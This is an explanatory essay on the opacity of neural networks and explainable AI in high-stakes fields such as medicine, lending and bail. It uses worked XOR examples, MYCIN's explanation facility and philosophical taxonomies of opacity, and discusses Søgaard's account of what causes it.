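# The opacity of neural networks and the case for explaining their decisions in high-stakes uses

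## Neural networks, their internal representations, and what it means to explain a decision

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Programmers choose the number of units and their connections, but they do not write rules for telling a malignant mole from a harmless one, or a safe borrower from a risky one. The network learns to make these distinctions through training on examples, which adjusts the numbers on its connections. Anyone with access to the trained network can read all of these numbers, but even an expert who does so often cannot explain why the network gives the outputs it does. This problem is called opacity, and philosophers distinguish several kinds. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain network outputs in ways people can understand. Such explanations matter most in fields like medicine,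 lending and criminal justice, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Each unit in a network does the same small calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

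z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

a = f(z)

The tutorial chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* uses the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps a unit's weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A large negative sum gives nearly 0, a sum of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive sum gives nearly 1. The method in that chapter dates from the 1980s, but the unit has hardly changed. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* define it the same way, as a weighted sum plus a bias followed by a nonlinear function.

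Units are arranged in layers, with hidden units between the input units that hold the data and the output units that give the answer. The classic task that needs hidden units is exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single output unit that switches on above some threshold θ cannot do this. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ must be above zero. It has to switch on for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

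Two hidden units, H1 and H2, get round the difficulty. The weights below are invented for the purpose, and they solve the task.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5.8 from input 1, 6.1 from input 2 | −2.7 |
| H2 | 4.9 from input 1, 4.6 from input 2 | −7.2 |
| Output | 8.3 from H1, −8.9 from H2 | −3.8 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. The sum at H1 is 5.8 + 6.1 − 2.7 = 9.2, which the logistic function turns into an activation of 1.00 (to two decimals). The sum at H2 is 4.9 + 4.6 − 7.2 = 2.3, which becomes 0.91. The output unit then receives about 8.3 × 1.00 − 8.9 × 0.91 − 3.8, or roughly −3.6, so its activation is 0.03, close to the correct answer of 0. The results for the other three input pairs are as follows.

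| Input | H1 | H2 | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0 |

All nine of the network's numbers are visible, and a reader can check them with a pocket calculator. But none of them is a reason for the network's output. The weight of −8.9 means only that activity in H2 pushes the output down. To find a reason, someone has to run all four inputs, compare the results, and notice that H1 comes on when at least one input is on, while H2 comes on only when both are. They can then conclude that the network computes "one or the other, and not both". This explanation is the reader's own work, and it was feasible because there were only four cases and two hidden units to compare, whereas the networks behind today's chatbots have billions of weights.

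A second network with different weights gives the same answers in a different way. H1 has weights 7.1 and −6.8 with bias −3.4, H2 has −7.3 and 6.9 with bias −3.2, and the output unit has 7.6 and 7.9 with bias −3.9. For the input 1, 1 the output is again 0.03, but the hidden activations are 0.04 and 0.03 instead of 1.00 and 0.91. H1 now detects "input 1 without input 2", H2 detects the reverse, and the output unit activates if either does. A user who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart.

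### Where the numbers come from

Training starts from small random weights. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* describes one XOR network that starts this way. Before training, with both inputs at 1, its hidden units had activations of 0.64 and 0.40, and its output was 0.61. The target was 0, so the error, target minus output, was −0.61. The training procedure multiplies this error by the slope of the logistic function, a(1 − a), where a is the output, and gets an error signal of −0.146. It then changes each weight into the output unit by the product of the learning rate (a small constant), the error signal, and the activation of the unit the connection comes from. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit with activation 0.64 drops by about 0.05.

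Hidden units have no targets, so the procedure calculates their error signals from the error signal at the output. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the output's error signal by the weight linking the unit to the output and by the slope at the hidden unit. This backward pass gives back propagation its name, and it extends to any number of layers. In the chapter's example, very little changed during the first 30 passes through the four cases. After about 210 passes, one hidden unit had begun to act as an "or" detector. The error then fell quickly, and training stopped before pass 300. Repeating the exercise from other random starting weights can produce other solutions, including the "one without the other" scheme above.

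*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), the report that introduced many researchers to this procedure, compares a hand-built XOR network with a trained one. The hand-built network had direct links from input to output and a single hidden unit. Its designers gave that unit a threshold of 1.5 so that it would come on only when both inputs were on, and a weight of −2 so that it would then shut the output off. The trained network learned roughly the reverse after 558 passes, with a hidden unit that came on when *neither* input was on. Rumelhart and colleagues could describe this solution in a few lines, but only after examining the trained network.

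A representation is the list of activations in a layer, treated as information about the input. In the first network above, the hidden representation of the input 1, 1 is the pair (1.00, 0.91). Trained representations can be odd even when the task is trivial. In another experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network eight inputs, eight outputs and only three hidden units, and trained it to switch on whichever output matched the active input. Three on-off units have eight settings, so the obvious solution is a binary code, and training often produced one. In the run they printed, though, one input had the code (0.5, 0, 0) and another had (1, 0, 0.5). These codes worked well, but nobody had picked them, and nothing in the network records what the values of 0.5 are for.

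### A program that could list its rules

An older type of program contained readable reasons because people had written them in. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on severe infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules obtained from specialists. One rule, translated into English, is that if the organism's gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and the organism is round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conclusion should be believed if the conditions hold.

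*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program's rules were built from a library of about 60 pieces, each with an English template, so it could translate any rule into English automatically. During a consultation it also kept a "history tree", a record of each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. In one session MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category and listed three facts already established. It then printed the rule it was applying, rule 37, under which those facts and an infection acquired outside hospital would be strong evidence for the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician typed WHY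 again, MYCIN showed the rule that used the category to identify the organism. The physician could also type HOW to ask where a fact had come from. MYCIN cited rule 27 with its certainty factors for one fact, and for another it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered.

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting, the group realized that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician, and the command later became WHY.

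In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, William Clancey describes trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and being surprised by how little its explanations helped them. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason, so it could not explain the rule to a student who asked. It also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which someone had typed in the rules. Clancey adds that physicians who follow such rules very often cannot say why the rules are correct.

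When learned networks replaced rule-based programs, medicine lost explanations that a specialist could dispute rule by rule. It did not lose a full account of the reasons behind a diagnosis, because MYCIN never had one. A MYCIN trace listed the rules that had produced the conclusion, in terms physicians already used, so a specialist who disagreed could point to rule 37 and have it changed. A network can supply a trace too, consisting of the activations of all its units for a given input. That trace is complete, but its entries are numbers like 0.91, and none corresponds to a claim about the patient that a specialist could dispute. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) write in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that even where people understand the mathematics of such models, the models lack an explicit, declarative representation of knowledge from which to build an explanation.

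### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Surveys of explainable AI define these words in conflicting ways. The working definitions below distinguish three things that the earlier examples of the XOR network and MYCIN showed to be different.

*Transparency* is the extent to which people can inspect a system's code, weights, and training data. The XOR network is fully transparent, but a commercial credit model that its owner keeps secret is not, even if it is only a short list of rules.

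*Interpretability* is the extent to which a person can follow, in terms they understand, how a system gets from input to output. It depends on the person as well as the system. For example, MYCIN's rules were much more interpretable to an infectious-disease physician than to a patient.

An *explanation* is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced one or more of its outputs. A system that is hard to interpret can still come with explanations, good or bad.

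An explanation can cover a single decision or the whole model. "The output was low because both inputs were on" explains one decision of the XOR network, while "The output is high when exactly one input is on" explains the model. MYCIN had separate routines for the two kinds of question. When a user asked how it had identified a particular organism as *E. coli*, it searched the record of that consultation. When a user asked how it decides in general that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, it searched the rule base. A refused loan applicant usually wants an explanation of that one decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow the lender's model needs an explanation of the whole model, which even a large number of explanations of individual refusals may not provide.

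The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, performs a computation that a person can follow. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. For the XOR network and the input 1, 1, a very simple post hoc method would be to switch input 2 off and watch the output rise from 0.03 to 0.97. The resulting explanation is that the output was low because input 2 was on as well as input 1. This is correct for both sets of weights given earlier, so it cannot show which of the two routes the network took. Holzinger and colleagues call the inherently interpretable approach ante-hoc and the other post-hoc, and they describe post-hoc systems as explaining specific decisions, not whole systems. Post hoc methods are commonly used this way, but they can also explain a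 whole model, for example by fitting a small decision tree to a network's overall behaviour.

### High-stakes uses

A use is high-stakes if a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. The same program can have both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. For example, a face-matching network can be used to sort holiday photographs or by police to pick out a suspect.

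In medicine, a doctor may have to choose drugs for a patient with meningitis while the evidence is still only circumstantial, and an error can kill the patient. MYCIN had special rules for this situation. In credit, a bank may refuse a mortgage because a model predicts default. The bank cannot easily detect a mistaken refusal, since the applicant has no chance to repay a loan that was never made. In criminal justice, a judge deciding on bail may consult a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to be arrested again. If the score is too high, someone who posed little danger may be jailed until trial.

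In all three cases, a person or an institution is responsible for the consequences. The MYCIN group gave this as one of its reasons for building explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, so they must understand why a consultant, whether a colleague or a program, recommends what it does. The group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a clinical advice system they would accept.

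## Kinds of opacity and what causes them

A physician who is responsible for a decision may be unable to understand a program's advice for different reasons. The company that made the program may keep it secret, the physician may lack the training to read it, or even the people who built it may not understand it. Philosophers and computer scientists have classified these reasons in several ways.

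Suppose a hospital buys a program that estimates a patient's risk of emergency readmission within 30 days of going home. The program is a deep neural network, which means it has many hidden layers, and it has two million weights. The vendor trained it on the records of 400,000 earlier patients and does not disclose the weights. The program estimates a risk of 0.62 for a 71-year-old man recovering from pneumonia. The ward keeps him in, and he asks the nurse why.

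### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The general notion of *epistemic opacity* comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. Under his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to rely on its results. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the limits of human nature. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person's knowledge or nature. The hospital's program is opaque to the nurse, and it is probably essentially opaque to everyone, including the company's engineers. An engineer reading one weight a second without stopping could read all two million in 23 days, but nobody could keep them in mind together and work out what they do to a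 patient's record.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of opacity can be removed. Greif sorts them into two camps. One treats opacity as a technical problem that better explanation methods can in principle solve, while the other treats it as essential, either to computation in general or to particular types of AI system.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) named three causes of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which machine learning operates. All three apply at the hospital. The company withholds the weights, the nurse lacks the training to read them, and the engineers, who have both access and training, cannot make sense of them at that scale. A disclosure law could end the secrecy and a course could fix the illiteracy, but neither would solve the problem of scale.

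Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of opacity, each at a different level of a computer system. *Functional* opacity concerns the algorithm, *structural* opacity concerns the code that implements it, and *run* opacity concerns a particular execution of that code on a particular machine. The company's engineers wrote the hospital program's code and can read it, so structural opacity is slight for them. Run opacity would matter if a hardware fault had distorted that morning's estimate and no log recorded it. The main difficulty is functional opacity, because nobody can say what rule the two million weights implement.

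Florian Boge (2022) drew another distinction, between the *how-opacity* and *what-opacity* of deep networks. How-opacity concerns how training data change the function a network computes, and what-opacity concerns what the network has learned as a result. The hospital's engineers cannot trace how 400,000 records produced the final weights, or say which features of a patient the network now responds to. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks and does not reduce to how-opacity.

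In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) grades models by how far a person can follow them. A model is *fathomable* if someone can take its inputs and parameters (learned numbers such as weights) and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. This requires few inputs and a linear model, in which each input adds a fixed multiple of itself to the result. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too large to take in at once, but a person can still inspect it piece by piece, so Zerilli calls it *intelligible*. Deep networks are only *tractable*, meaning that every operation in them is exactly defined and computable, as in any program.

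The hospital's model would have been fathomable if it were a paper form that added points for age, previous admissions and length of stay, and intelligible if it were a linear formula with 5,000 terms for diagnoses and drugs. The network it bought is merely tractable. Zerilli regards the network as different in kind from the long formula. The formula is hard to understand only because people can't hold all its terms in memory, whereas the network's inputs interact so much that nobody can disentangle their effects. His examples do not quite fit his criterion, though, because he makes linearity the mark of an intelligible model but also counts random forests, which are large sets of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting and are not linear.

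Mann and colleagues combine many such accounts into a list of eight sources of opacity. Architectural sources lie in the structure of the system, analytical sources in the lack of means to analyse it, and socio-technical sources in the organisations around it. The hospital cases in the table are invented.

| Source | Group | At the hospital | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Architectural | Two million interacting weights | Simplify the model or the explanation |
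| Foreign representation | Architectural | Hidden units respond to patterns with no medical name | Match the patterns to known concepts, or coin new ones |
| Missing skills | Analytical | The nurse cannot read code | Teach nurses, or write explanations for them |
| Missing tools | Analytical | Staff have no software for examining networks | Develop or obtain it |
| Lacking resources | Analytical | An analysis costs more than the hospital can pay | Find money or a cheaper method |
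| Epistemic dependence | Socio-technical | Physicians and engineers cannot check each other's work | Cooperate, and build institutions people can trust |
| Lost knowledge | Socio-technical | The programmer who prepared the laboratory data left no notes | Keep documentation, or reconstruct the work |
| Intentional concealment | Socio-technical | The company withholds the weights | Require disclosure, or use open-source software |

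To find out which source of opacity matters, they suggest asking first whether anyone is hiding the system, and then whether the relevant experts also find it opaque. If the experts understand it, other people find it opaque because they lack the experts' knowledge. At the hospital, the engineers are as puzzled as the nurse, so disclosure and teaching would not be enough. The remaining possible causes are complexity and foreign representation.

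Opacity has so many sources that the word may not name a single problem. Beisbart (2026) describes two ways to clarify it. One is to accept "opacity" as an umbrella term for various difficulties with machine learning, and the other is to reserve it for a specific problem that helps explain those difficulties.

### Søgaard's test of five possible causes

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard leaves aside secrecy, software and hardware and considers only the learned function and how training produced it. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from the training data. The distinction matches two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that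 earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. It also loosely matches Boge's what-opacity and how-opacity. But Søgaard doubts that deep networks are special, because researchers commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods too.

Earlier writers had blamed five properties of deep networks for their opacity:

- *size*, the number of parameters;
- *continuity*, the use of continuous values instead of discrete symbols;
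- *nonlinearity*;
- *instrumentality*, the reliance on internal variables with no defined meaning;
- *incrementality*, training on small batches of data, one after another.

To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard starts from a small model that people can already understand, adds the property, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. One of his reviewers recognised this as John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single respect. Removing the property from an opaque network to see whether the network becomes transparent would fail if there were more than one cause. A book that is hard because of its topic and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

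His two starting models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each input value occurs in each class and combines the results as if the inputs were independent. For the hospital, naive Bayes would record the share of readmitted patients who had heart failure, the share of other patients who had it, and the same two shares for every other item in the record.

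Both models become inference-opaque when they are large enough. For many problems, a person can't explain a huge Naive Bayes model's verdict by picking out a few parameters, because too many of them matter. If four positive words outweigh two negative ones in a 50-word film review, that adequately explains the verdict, but a much longer review may have too many words on each side for a reader to hold in memory. Nor can a person follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions. Size does not make the training opaque, however. If 18% of readmitted patients had heart failure, the corresponding parameter is 0.18, and anyone with the records can check it, no matter how many other parameters there are.

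Continuous values alone don't make a model opaque. People can follow a small Naive Bayes model, even though it calculates with probabilities, and a decision tree that splits patients by exact age and height is also easy to read.

Decision trees are already nonlinear, so they also count against nonlinearity as the cause of opacity. The nonlinear functions inside networks are often simple. The most common, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged, and many tax systems use similar thresholds. Søgaard chains two threshold rules to show that a sequence is manageable. If x is above 30, let f be 3x + 4, and otherwise let f be x. Then, if f is above 15, the answer is 4f + 3, and otherwise it is x. The result is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. A very long chain would be baffling, but he attributes that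 to its size.

This is also Søgaard's answer to Zerilli, whose criterion treats anything nonlinear as unintelligible. A rule that labels a small model "confident" when its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear, but it is easy to apply. Søgaard adds that programmers can generally translate a deep network into a decision tree, so if networks are always unintelligible, decision trees should be too.

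When philosophers complain that hidden units have no inherent meaning, they often have instrumentality in mind. Søgaard compares hidden units to latent variables in science, which researchers infer rather than observe. Physicists treat the product of volume and density as one variable, mass, and a small decision tree that used mass would still be transparent. Statisticians also regard clustering methods as transparent, although the resulting groups may match no category in the world. A hidden unit can combine hundreds of inputs in a complicated way, but Søgaard again attributes that difficulty to size.

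Incrementality affects training-opacity but not inference-opacity, the opposite of size. Suppose a network reaches a certain set of weights after long training. A random number generator could, by an extremely unlikely chance, produce the same weights with no training. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally hard to understand, so training history cannot affect inference-opacity. It does affect training-opacity, because even in a network with two weights, each weight may depend on millions of examples and on their order, which engineers usually do not keep. The exception is a learning algorithm that guarantees the same result in any order, such as ID5R, a decision-tree method that Søgaard cites.

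| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless order makes no difference to the result |

On this account the hospital's program is inference-opaque because it has two million weights, and training-opaque because the company trained it batch by batch.

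### Causes that act together

Adding one property at a time reveals causes that are sufficient alone, but it can miss causes that work only in combination. For example, the hidden unit H2 in the first XOR network needs both inputs on. Someone who started with both inputs off and turned on each one alone would see H2 stay below 0.1, and might conclude that neither input had much effect on it. Nonlinearity and instrumentality could in principle also produce opacity only in combination.

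Søgaard raises this objection himself and gives two replies. First, not all deep networks have all five properties, since some omit nonlinear activation functions and others use binary parameters. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are several other learning algorithms, including online random forests, which update their trees as new data arrive, and random forests are usually considered inference-transparent. Second, he has found no example of a small inference-opaque model, however instrumental the model or incremental its training. He proposes as a bold hypothesis that there are none, but admits he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause.

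The comparison with random forests supports him less than it seems to. By his own result, large random forests are inference-opaque, despite how people usually describe them, so only small ones can count as evidence. A small online random forest shows that instrumentality and incrementality can occur together without inference-opacity, but many other combinations remain untested. For those, he relies on not having found a counterexample.

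Interactions between parameters also affect *how* opaque a large model is. A balanced decision tree with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) endpoints reaches any one of them in 20 yes-or-no questions. Nobody could grasp the whole tree, but a physician could read the man with pneumonia the 20 answers that led to his score. A fully connected network with the same number of parameters has no such short path, because every unit combines all the activations in the layer below. Søgaard's definition concerns a model's behaviour in general, so both models are inference-opaque, but a patient who wants the reason for one decision is much better off with the tree.

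Søgaard concedes part of this in a footnote. For some problems with N inputs, a network with a single hidden layer needs 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters (32,769 for 16 inputs), while the number a deeper network needs grows only in proportion to N. Some parameters therefore do much more complicated work than others, although he maintains that opacity still results from their number. Mann and colleagues avoid the problem by defining complexity as both the number of a system's elements and their interactions.

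The result for training also needs qualifying, because Søgaard classes the clustering method k-means as training-opaque even though its standard version uses all the data on every pass and so is not incremental in his sense. The method places a chosen number of centres at random among the data, assigns each data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. Søgaard's reason is that the final groups can depend on the random starting positions. The broader cause seems to be any influential choice that nobody recorded, such as the order of the batches. If the company had saved the starting weights and the order of the records, its engineers could in principle repeat the training exactly, but the log of every update to two million weights would be too large for anyone to understand.

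### Explanation as a shorter model

If size causes inference-opacity, an explanation has to be smaller than the model it explains, and a smaller account leaves things out. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a half-page summary has to drop more than a full page does. Research on automatic summaries calls this the trade-off between abstractiveness, or brevity, and faithfulness. He expresses the corresponding problem for networks as a quantity to minimise. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

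Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, oᵢ) + λk

Here oᵢ is the original network's output for case i, aᵢ is the shorter model's output, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The shorter model has k nonzero parameters, and λ is the penalty for each one. The invented figures below compare three possible summaries of the hospital's program on 1,000 patients, where ℓ is 1 whenever a summary and the program differ on whether a patient is high-risk.

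| Summary | k | Disagreements | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | 3 | 180 | 180.3 | 183 | **240** |
| Longer rule list | 12 | 90 | 91.2 | **102** | 330 |
| Small network | 200 | 20 | **40** | 220 | 4,020 |

Each choice of λ favours a different summary, and the formula does not determine which λ is right. A regulator checking the program might accept 200 parameters for greater accuracy, while a patient might need the three rules, even though they mispredict the program's verdict for 180 people in 1,000.

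Søgaard uses this trade-off to judge existing methods. Researchers can delete 95% of the parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left, far too many to follow. Saliency maps, which give each part of the input a single score, are simple enough to follow, but he cites research suggesting that they are unreliable. He is more hopeful about training a small model to imitate a large one, because much smaller models can often reproduce a large model's behaviour.

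However, the formula compares only outputs. The two XOR networks in the previous section gave the same answers but computed them differently, so each would count as an almost perfect summary of the other. A short rule list could likewise match the hospital's program for nearly every patient while relying on different information about them. For someone who wants the program's reasons, a faithful explanation has to describe how the program computed its outputs.

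### Whether size explains the lack of meaning

When Søgaard meets a hidden variable that is hard to understand, he attributes the difficulty to the number of inputs it combines. A small example shows what this may leave out. Suppose the hospital replaces its program with a network that has only three hidden units, and one of them computes the following sum, with each quantity scaled to a common range:

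0.6 × previous admissions − 0.9 × blood sodium + 0.4 × distance from home to hospital

A physician can calculate this hidden variable for any patient, but she cannot say what a high value means about the patient or judge whether it should raise the estimated risk. The comparison with mass favours Søgaard because physicists can measure mass independently and use it in many laws, whereas the hidden variable has no significance outside the network.

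The disagreement is about what it takes to "say why" a model gives an output. If a correct account of the calculation is enough, the three-unit network is transparent and is not a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. If the account must use terms that a specialist could dispute, as physicians could dispute MYCIN's rules, then a very small network can be opaque. Zerilli similarly distinguishes a formal explanation, which sets out the operations, from a semantic one, which describes what each part contributes to the result. He also borrows the psychologist David Marr's idea that some processes involve so many simultaneous interactions that the interactions are their own simplest description.

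Writers use "representation" in two senses, which can cause confusion here. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates a relational sense, in which a representation stands for something else, from a functional sense, which applies to patterns of activity in networks and brains. The hidden unit above has a function, since it changes the risk estimate. It may or may not also stand for something about the patient, and we can't tell which from the size of the network.

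Mann and colleagues describe a separate source of opacity, which they call foreign representation. It arises when training, rather than a programmer, produces codes that spread information over many units. Sometimes only the form of the code is foreign, as when a network has learned a pattern that corresponds to the human concept "tree". Researchers can then try to match the pattern to the concept. In other cases the content is foreign too, because the network responds to subtle regularities that mean nothing to people, and researchers may have to invent a concept or settle for an approximation. Shrinking a network would not necessarily solve either problem.

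*Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), by the philosophers Thomas Raleigh and Aleks Knoks, cites Søgaard, Boge, Creel, Zerilli and Marr alongside laboratory work on the contents of hidden units. One example is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on the idea that a network can fit more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Such work bears on the dispute about meaning because a unit in the hospital's program might respond to frailty or to a quirk in how one ward fills in its forms, and someone has to examine the unit to find out which.

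## Subsymbolic representations and the argument that they cannot be read

Neural networks often spread a concept such as frailty over many hidden units, so examining a single unit may not show whether the network represents it. Some writers conclude that nobody can read what a network has learned, while others think people can read it from patterns of activity across many units.

### Local and distributed coding

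*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can represent things. In a *local* representation, each thing has its own unit. A chimpanzee unit, for example, is active only for chimpanzees, so anyone with a list of what each unit represents can read the layer. In a *distributed* representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The network in the experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues had to use a distributed representation because it had only three hidden units to code eight inputs.

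In a distributed code, similar things share units, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, training strengthens the connections from the chimpanzee unit, and nothing changes for gorillas. With a distributed code, training changes the connections from every unit in the chimpanzee pattern. Many of those units also belong to the gorilla pattern, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like them, training reverses the change on the units that all apes share, and the link to onions remains only on the units that set chimpanzees apart.

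This makes the network harder to read, because every connection helps to store many facts and nobody can point to where any one fact is stored. MYCIN held its rule about the *Enterobacteriaceae* in one place, and a specialist could change it there. The network stores "chimpanzees like onions" as slight changes to many weights, most of which also affect its predictions about gorillas. Local codes can also mislead. Hinton and colleagues warn that a researcher who wires a network by hand may be wrong to think she understands it, because its behaviour may come from all its connections acting together.

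Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, based a hypothesis about human intuition on codes of this kind. (Connectionism models thought with neural networks.) In an ordinary program, a symbol such as the name of an organism in MYCIN refers to something in the world, and the program manipulates it according to rules. Smolensky places a network's units one level below such symbols. Each unit's activation is a "subsymbol", and a concept that a person would consciously use corresponds to a pattern over many units. He proposes that only a description at the level of units can generally be complete, formal and precise, while people can still describe the network in terms of concepts, but only partially, informally or approximately.

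One of his examples is a network that converted English verbs to the past tense. It represented "go" as a pattern over many phonetic features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician can read that feature because the designers chose it from existing theory. A subsymbolic unit can have a meaning, then, though a finer one than a word's. Many writers now use "subsymbolic" in a stronger sense, for representations whose individual elements have no fixed meaning of their own. Hidden units are the usual example, since training produces their code and nobody labels it.

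### Rotating a representation

A small example shows how single units can lose their meaning while the layer keeps all its information. Suppose a hospital model has a layer of two units. It codes heart failure as (1, 0) and living alone as (0, 1). The next unit multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 1, and adds the results to get a risk score. An engineer then rotates the code by 45 degrees, where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded:

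h₁′ = 0.71 (h₁ − h₂)

h₂′ = 0.71 (h₁ + h₂)

She rotates the next unit's weights to match, from (3, 1) to (1.41, 2.83). For a patient with heart failure, the score is now 1.41 × 0.71 + 2.83 × 0.71, which is still 3, allowing for rounding.

| Patient | Original code | Rotated code | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Heart failure | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 3 |
| Lives alone | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
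| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 4 |

No patient's score has changed, but each unit now responds to both concepts. The first unit is at 0 both for a patient with neither condition and for a patient with both. The second is at 0.71 for a patient with either condition alone. Neither unit is enough on its own to tell who has heart failure, but the two together are. Multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for every patient with heart failure and 0 for every patient without it. Heart failure now corresponds to a direction between the two units' axes in the space of activations.

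Rotating by any other angle would have worked too. As long as every step is linear, the units are only one of infinitely many equally good sets of axes, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single unit. In most networks, however, each unit applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum. If that function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, the original code stays the same, but the rotated code for the patient who lives alone changes from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which raises the score from 1 to 2.

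Choosing new weights for the next unit does not correct all the scores. Weights of 2.83 and 1.41 give the right scores for the first three patients in the table, but the patient with both conditions then scores 2 instead of 4. An engineer can still swap the two units or rescale them by positive amounts if she adjusts the surrounding weights, but she can no longer rotate the code freely. The units are special directions because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives researchers a reason to look for meanings in single neurons. However, they may not find one meaning in each neuron, because features may share neurons (superposition).

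### The argument that hidden layers cannot be read

The argument from subsymbolic coding to opacity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The single elements of a hidden layer have no fixed meaning.
2. An explanation must consist of parts that mean something to the person who receives it.
3. Therefore, inspecting the elements of a hidden layer does not yield an explanation.

The first premise holds in the rotated layer, and MYCIN's rules illustrate the second. But the conclusion is only about individual elements, and in the rotated layer a simple sum over two units recovered heart failure exactly. To conclude that nobody can read the layer at all, we would also need the premise that patterns of units have no recoverable meanings.

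The best-known support for such a claim is Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argue that thought needs representations with parts and a syntax, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Their evidence is that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Syntax explains this easily, since both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. A network that only switches on units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" cannot tell the two thoughts apart. If it had a separate unit for each whole thought, the ability to think one would be independent of the ability to think the other.

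Reasons for decisions also have this kind of structure. "The infection caused the kidney failure" and "the kidney failure caused the infection" contain the same concepts, but the patient needs different treatment in each case. If a hidden layer held only a collection of active features, a physician could label every one of them correctly and still not know the network's reason.

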